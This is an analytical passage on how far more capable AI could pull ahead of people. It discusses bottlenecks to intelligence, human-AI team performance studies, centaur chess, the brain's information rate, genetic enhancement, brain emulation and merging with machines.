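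Even a proof that no fast method exists for a problem might not restrict a more capable mind much, because the proof would apply to the worst cases and people usually want a good answer to an ordinary one. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow asks what anyone could do with a fast method, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

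### Waiting for the rest of the world

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*:

- **Slow experiments.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
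- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic or too complicated to predict far ahead.
- **Human institutions.** Laws, trial procedures and public distrust can delay a useful technology for decades.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that returns also diminish within research itself. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he disputes the prediction that machines will rapidly improve themselves until they are far beyond us. He points out that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, where performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

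Linear progress can still be substantial, however, depending on the scale used to measure it. In chess, for example, a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chips also became more than a million times as dense even though each researcher contributed less. If AI systems can do research, their owners can increase the number of researchers by copying them. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion, but those reasons have less bearing on how large the gap could eventually become.

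*Intermediate Superintelligence*, by the software engineer Steve Newman in Second Thoughts, considers AI that is only modestly better than people. An AI researcher, however clever, still has to wait while expensive hardware trains a model. Newman suspects that a million Einsteins working together would spend much of their time on routine jobs or waiting for results. He can't tell whether superintelligent AI would speed up AI research by a factor of three or a thousand. He thinks this depends on how often people miss discoveries they could have made from data they already have.

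When GPT-4 was the leading model, Newman also wondered whether the most complex tasks leave the least room to outperform people. Computers were then astronomically better than people at multiplication, moderately better at chess and worse at writing large programs. The proofs of 2026 count against that idea, at least in mathematics. They needed no new data or experiments, and people had missed some of them for decades.

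### Small advantages and ways round

Newman also explains how a small advantage can become a large one. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. A mind that was 20 per cent better at each of ten stages would be ahead by a factor of

1.2^10 ≈ 6.2

if the gains multiplied.

A better plan can also remove most of the work. In a puzzle that Newman retells, two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. Solvers can find the fly's total distance by adding up its ever shorter trips as an infinite series, or they can notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

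More productive thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. Suppose a ten-year project consists of three years of thinking and seven of waiting. A mind that thought 6.2 times as productively would still need about seven and a half years. To finish much sooner, it would also have to reduce the waiting.

A more intelligent mind could sometimes succeed with fewer experiments, even if each one took as long as before. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually reaches patients. If a more capable mind could choose candidates so well that half succeeded, a company would need to put about two drugs through trials for each success instead of ten. Sotala adds that a mind can often learn from existing records instead of waiting for new experience, as chess players do when they study old games.

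Working out the shape of a protein in the laboratory could take months or years, but Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. AlphaFold can do this without a new experiment because it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already worked out over about half a century.

Amodei expects the same pattern more generally: the outside world will limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but capable AI will gradually find ways around many of the obstacles. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That tenfold gain would be extraordinary, but it is small compared with the speed advantages that physics seems to permit.

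### Where could a more capable mind pull furthest ahead?

| Kind of task | Example | Possible lead over people |
|---|---|---|
| People can already reach the ceiling | Noughts and crosses | None |
| Predicting a chaotic system | Rain in one town a month from now | Forecasts that stay useful for a few more days |
| Searching where no better method exists | A puzzle that can be solved only by trying every setting | Slightly larger puzzles |
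| Waiting for slow events | Checking a drug for side effects after ten years | Fewer failed trials, but each takes as long |
| Getting other people's consent | Persuading governments to ratify a treaty | Uncertain, because some may refuse any offer |
| Beating an opponent | Chess | Nearly every win, even with a modest lead in skill |
| Long reasoning that is quick to check | Mathematics and much of programming | Very large, with no known ceiling |

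Most big projects mix several of these. A machine might design a power station in an afternoon, then wait years for permits, concrete and steel. It would design the station far faster than human engineers could, but finish the whole project only a little sooner.

Things that seem unpredictable can also become predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory and enough instruments. Some other things, such as how a particular person will behave next year, may seem unpredictable today only because nobody knows what to measure.

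## Could people keep up by joining with machines or enhancing themselves?

People already work with AI systems, and they might one day think partly with implants, choose their children's genes or live as software. Yet comparisons between people and machines are usually based on people who work alone and stay as they are.

A hybrid of person and machine might do as well as the machine alone, in which case people could keep up just by staying connected to it. The hybrid might do better than either one alone if each partner caught the other's mistakes. Or the human part might make the hybrid perform worse, and machines working by themselves would outperform it.

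### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a fairly large gain. But they scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone, so on average, using only the stronger one would have given better results.

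| Comparisons | Team's score against the better partner |
|---|---|
| All 370 | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (possibly chance) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

In two tasks from one set of experiments, people working with an AI outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also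 bad at judging when to trust it.

When a machine improves, a person whose corrections used to help can also start making the results worse, even if the person's skill stays the same. Suppose someone corrects 40 per cent of a machine's mistakes but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its right answers.

| Machine alone | Machine and person |
|---|---|
| 70% right | 78.5% right |
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

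A sensible person would overrule the best machine less often, but even someone with perfect judgement could add only one percentage point to its score.

The results are similar for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers about it. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better partner working alone. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, though those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

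Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report a more hopeful result from 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even a small model that scored 39 per cent alone raised people's chance of a right answer by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

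Conversation with the AI may explain the difference. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed experiments in which the AI gave advice that people could not question or discuss. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

However, GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and it missed 29 per cent of the marks, which left room for a human partner to raise the score. A leading model of late 2026 would probably miss far fewer on questions like these. Dividing up the work looks more promising in the long run, but only while the person does some parts of the job better.

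### When did chess players stop helping their computers?

Chess has the longest record of teams that combine a human and a computer. In May 1998, Kasparov beat the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. A month later they played a match in which both could consult a computer, and they tied 3–3 because the machines cancelled out most of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

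Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won the first, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were weaker players but very good at using their programs.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later compared 850 performances from these tournaments with about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he measured how often each player or team chose the move preferred by Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. Mixed teams produced 85 of the 100 best performances by that measure. But when Regan ranked them by the average size of their mistakes, the programs did slightly better than the teams. The teams probably had an advantage, but not a huge one.

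Teams of people and computers once had an advantage over computers alone in chess, but they lost it. In 2017 a program won a freestyle chess tournament, open to programs and mixed teams, and the best mixed team came third. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), programs have for years been too strong for human help to make sense. People used to add strength by choosing between the moves that different programs suggested, but now another program makes that choice.

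The human contribution therefore disappeared sometime between 2008 and 2017, at least in games played in one sitting. Programs passed the highest human rating in about 2006, so people stayed useful for perhaps a decade after becoming the weaker partner. Mathematics may now be at a similar stage. People still guide some of the AI systems that prove new theorems, while others usually get a single prompt per problem. One board game is not enough to predict how long this stage will last.

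### Would a faster link to the brain help?

Elon Musk has said that Neuralink is meant to give people a connection fast enough to join with AI, because communicating through the fingers is too slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that the brain is about as slow as the fingers. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on information at roughly 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing.

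One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024. A fast typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the language is so predictable. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

Slight differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

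To find out whether finger movement limits the rate, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, which gives a rate of nearly 12 bits a second for perception alone. Their other examples range from 5 bits a second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

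The senses collect far more. A single colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The brain thus discards all but about one part in 100 million of what the eye detects. Zheng and Meister attribute much of this difference to people being able to follow only one line of thought at a time, whereas the eye processes a whole scene at once. Even a chess grandmaster, for example, considers possible moves one by one.

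If this is right, a faster link would be idle most of the time because the person could not keep up with it. It could do little to shorten the 145 years that someone would need to study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second and could just as well use a telephone.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as information, though. Speech carries about 39 bits a second if researchers count syllables, but about 13 by the method used for the typist. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious control of standing and walking. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing the body's basic posture takes about 465 bits a second. Angle heads the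 implant company Paradromics and so has an interest in higher figures. Meister replies in Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that he knows of no case of unconscious processing that exceeds the limit. Even if Angle is right, quick control of posture would help someone operate a robot but not follow a proof.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. The brain might contain a faster stream of plans or ideas that nobody has measured yet. Jiang expects better implants to bring real gains at first, then smaller and smaller ones. For example, an implant may detect several words a person is considering, but the person still has to choose which to say.

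The number also measures only input and output. A chess player who spends an hour choosing among 32 possible moves produces five bits, yet may have thought very hard. A person can also start a lot of machine work with a few bits, for example by typing "prove this conjecture". A hybrid with a slow link could therefore still be powerful, but the slow link suggests that the machine would do most of the thinking.

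### Choosing genes

Biological enhancement would improve the human part itself. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated what parents could gain by fertilising several eggs in a laboratory and choosing the embryo with the best genes for intelligence. The expected gain in IQ points is

*i* × *r* × 7.5.

Here *i* is how many standard deviations the best of a group typically is above the group's average, and *r* is how closely the genetic test tracks the real differences between embryos. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that those differences have a standard deviation of 7.5 points within a family and that the test is perfect, so *r* equals 1.

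| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for five generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | under 130 |

Real tests have been much weaker. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos with the tests then available would add about 2.5 points, less than a quarter of the figure in the table. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect, was telling customers to expect more than six. Many couples also get far fewer than ten usable embryos from a round of treatment.

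The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that the long-term potential is far greater. He supposes that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and compares a person's genes to 10,000 tosses of a coin. The average number of heads is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. Someone with heads every time would be

(10,000 − 5,000) / 50 = 100 standard deviations

above average. Hsu doubts that IQ scores mean anything at that level, but he is confident that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived.

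Later genetic research supports one of Hsu's assumptions but weakens the hope of applying it soon. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues studied three million people and found nearly 4,000 variants linked to how long people stay in education, each with a very small effect. But the variants' apparent effects shrink by almost half in comparisons within families, and embryo selection can use only the remaining effect. They shrink partly because parents who pass on helpful variants also tend to provide helpful homes.

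Hsu also has to assume that each variant would still add its usual amount in a person who had all the others. Farm animals give this some support. By 2005, breeders had produced chickens that, on the same feed, weighed over four times as much at eight weeks as a breed from 1957. But fast-growing chickens often have bad legs and weak hearts, and nobody knows what the equivalent problems would be in a brain.

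Genetic enhancement would take a long time even if everything worked. A child conceived in 2027 would start work as a researcher in about 2050, and ten human generations take about 250 years. By comparison, AI models went from the level of an average person to that of an expert on technical tests in 29 months. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a possible shortcut, which is to breed several generations in the laboratory by growing eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells. Japanese researchers produced healthy mice from eggs grown this way in 2012. Even with this shortcut, the last generation of people would still have to grow up.

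Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, accepts that inherited improvements might take hundreds or thousands of years, and hopes that adults will edit their own genes instead. In his example, mice with extra copies of one gene learned faster but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce expects people to combine such changes with implanted AI. The gene editing Hsu imagines could not make neurons fire as fast as transistors switch, so enhanced people might close some of the gap in quality but hardly any of the gap in speed.

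### Would emulated people do better?

An emulated person would not have that problem. If the hardware ran the emulation 1,000 times faster, ten bits a second would become 10,000, and a year of study would take less than nine hours. The owner of the hardware could also copy an emulated person as easily as an AI model, whereas nobody can copy the living brain of someone with an implant.

The economist Robin Hanson explored the possible consequences of brain emulation in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people, and to run typically about 1,000 times faster than a living brain. Emulations could also enhance themselves more safely than living people can, by trying a change on a copy and going back to the saved version if it went wrong.

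Emulations would still have trouble competing with AI systems designed for a particular job. An emulation has to reproduce a whole brain, including the parts that manage hunger and balance. If a purpose-built system could do an accountant's work with a hundredth of the computation, an owner could run a hundred of them for the price of one emulated accountant. Emulations could remove the parts they didn't need, but after enough such changes they might have little left in common with people.

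Brain emulation also lags behind AI. The best existing emulations reproduce a few behaviours of worms and flies, while AI systems already outperform people at much intellectual work. AI might help scientists emulate a human brain sooner, but it would then already be ahead when the first emulation ran. The person who was scanned, if still alive, would think no faster than before.

### The slowest part of a merged mind

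Kurzweil thinks people can merge with machines and keep their living brains. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that during the 2030s tiny robots in the blood will connect the upper layers of the cortex to simulated neurons in data centres. He compares this to the growth of our ancestors' cortex, but without the limit set by the skull. The artificial part could keep growing while the living part stayed the same size, so most of a person's thinking would eventually happen outside the head.

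The brain offers some support for this idea. About 200 million nerve fibres join its two halves, which normally work together as one mind. Even if each fibre carried only one bit a second, the connection would be 20 million times faster than Zheng and Meister's ten bits a second. A similar link between a brain and a computer could let the computer contribute to a thought before the person put it into words. But Neuralink's implant has only about a thousand electrodes, and nobody knows how to make brain tissue and a computer share a thought.

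The usual reply to Kurzweil is that the living part would become the slow step. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work at human speed, and the machine can do 99 of them. The last hour has to happen in the living brain, perhaps because the person wants to understand the plan and approve it. If the machine works *S* times faster than a person, the merged mind needs

99 / *S* + 1 hours.

| Machine's speed | Machine alone | Merged mind | How much longer the merged mind takes |
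|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 10 hours | 10.9 hours | 1.09 times |
| 1,000 times | 6 minutes | 66 minutes | 11 times |
| 1 million times | 0.36 seconds | 1 hour | 10,000 times |

Amdahl's law applies here too, so the merged mind can never work more than 100 times faster than an unaided person, however fast its artificial part becomes. The human hour is a small part of the total time when the machine is ten times faster than people, but almost all of it when the machine is a million times faster.

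Kurzweil could answer that people would move more of their thinking into the artificial part. If the living brain's share fell from an hour to a minute, the limit would rise from 100 times human speed to 6,000. But the living brain would then contribute very little to the work. A merged mind could match the machine at any speed only if nothing ever had to wait for the living brain, and its capability would then be that of the machine. The person might still own the results and set the machine's goals, as a monarch can rule through far more able ministers.

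An hour of human thought also adds little delay when the rest of the work is slow. If a drug trial takes seven years, a doctor can spend a week thinking about the results and barely delay the project. In high-speed share trading, by contrast, programs buy and sell within millionths of a second, so people can only set the rules beforehand and check the outcome afterwards. People who joined with machines could therefore keep up longest in medicine, construction and diplomacy, and would probably fall behind soonest in mathematics and programming, where little besides the person slows the work.
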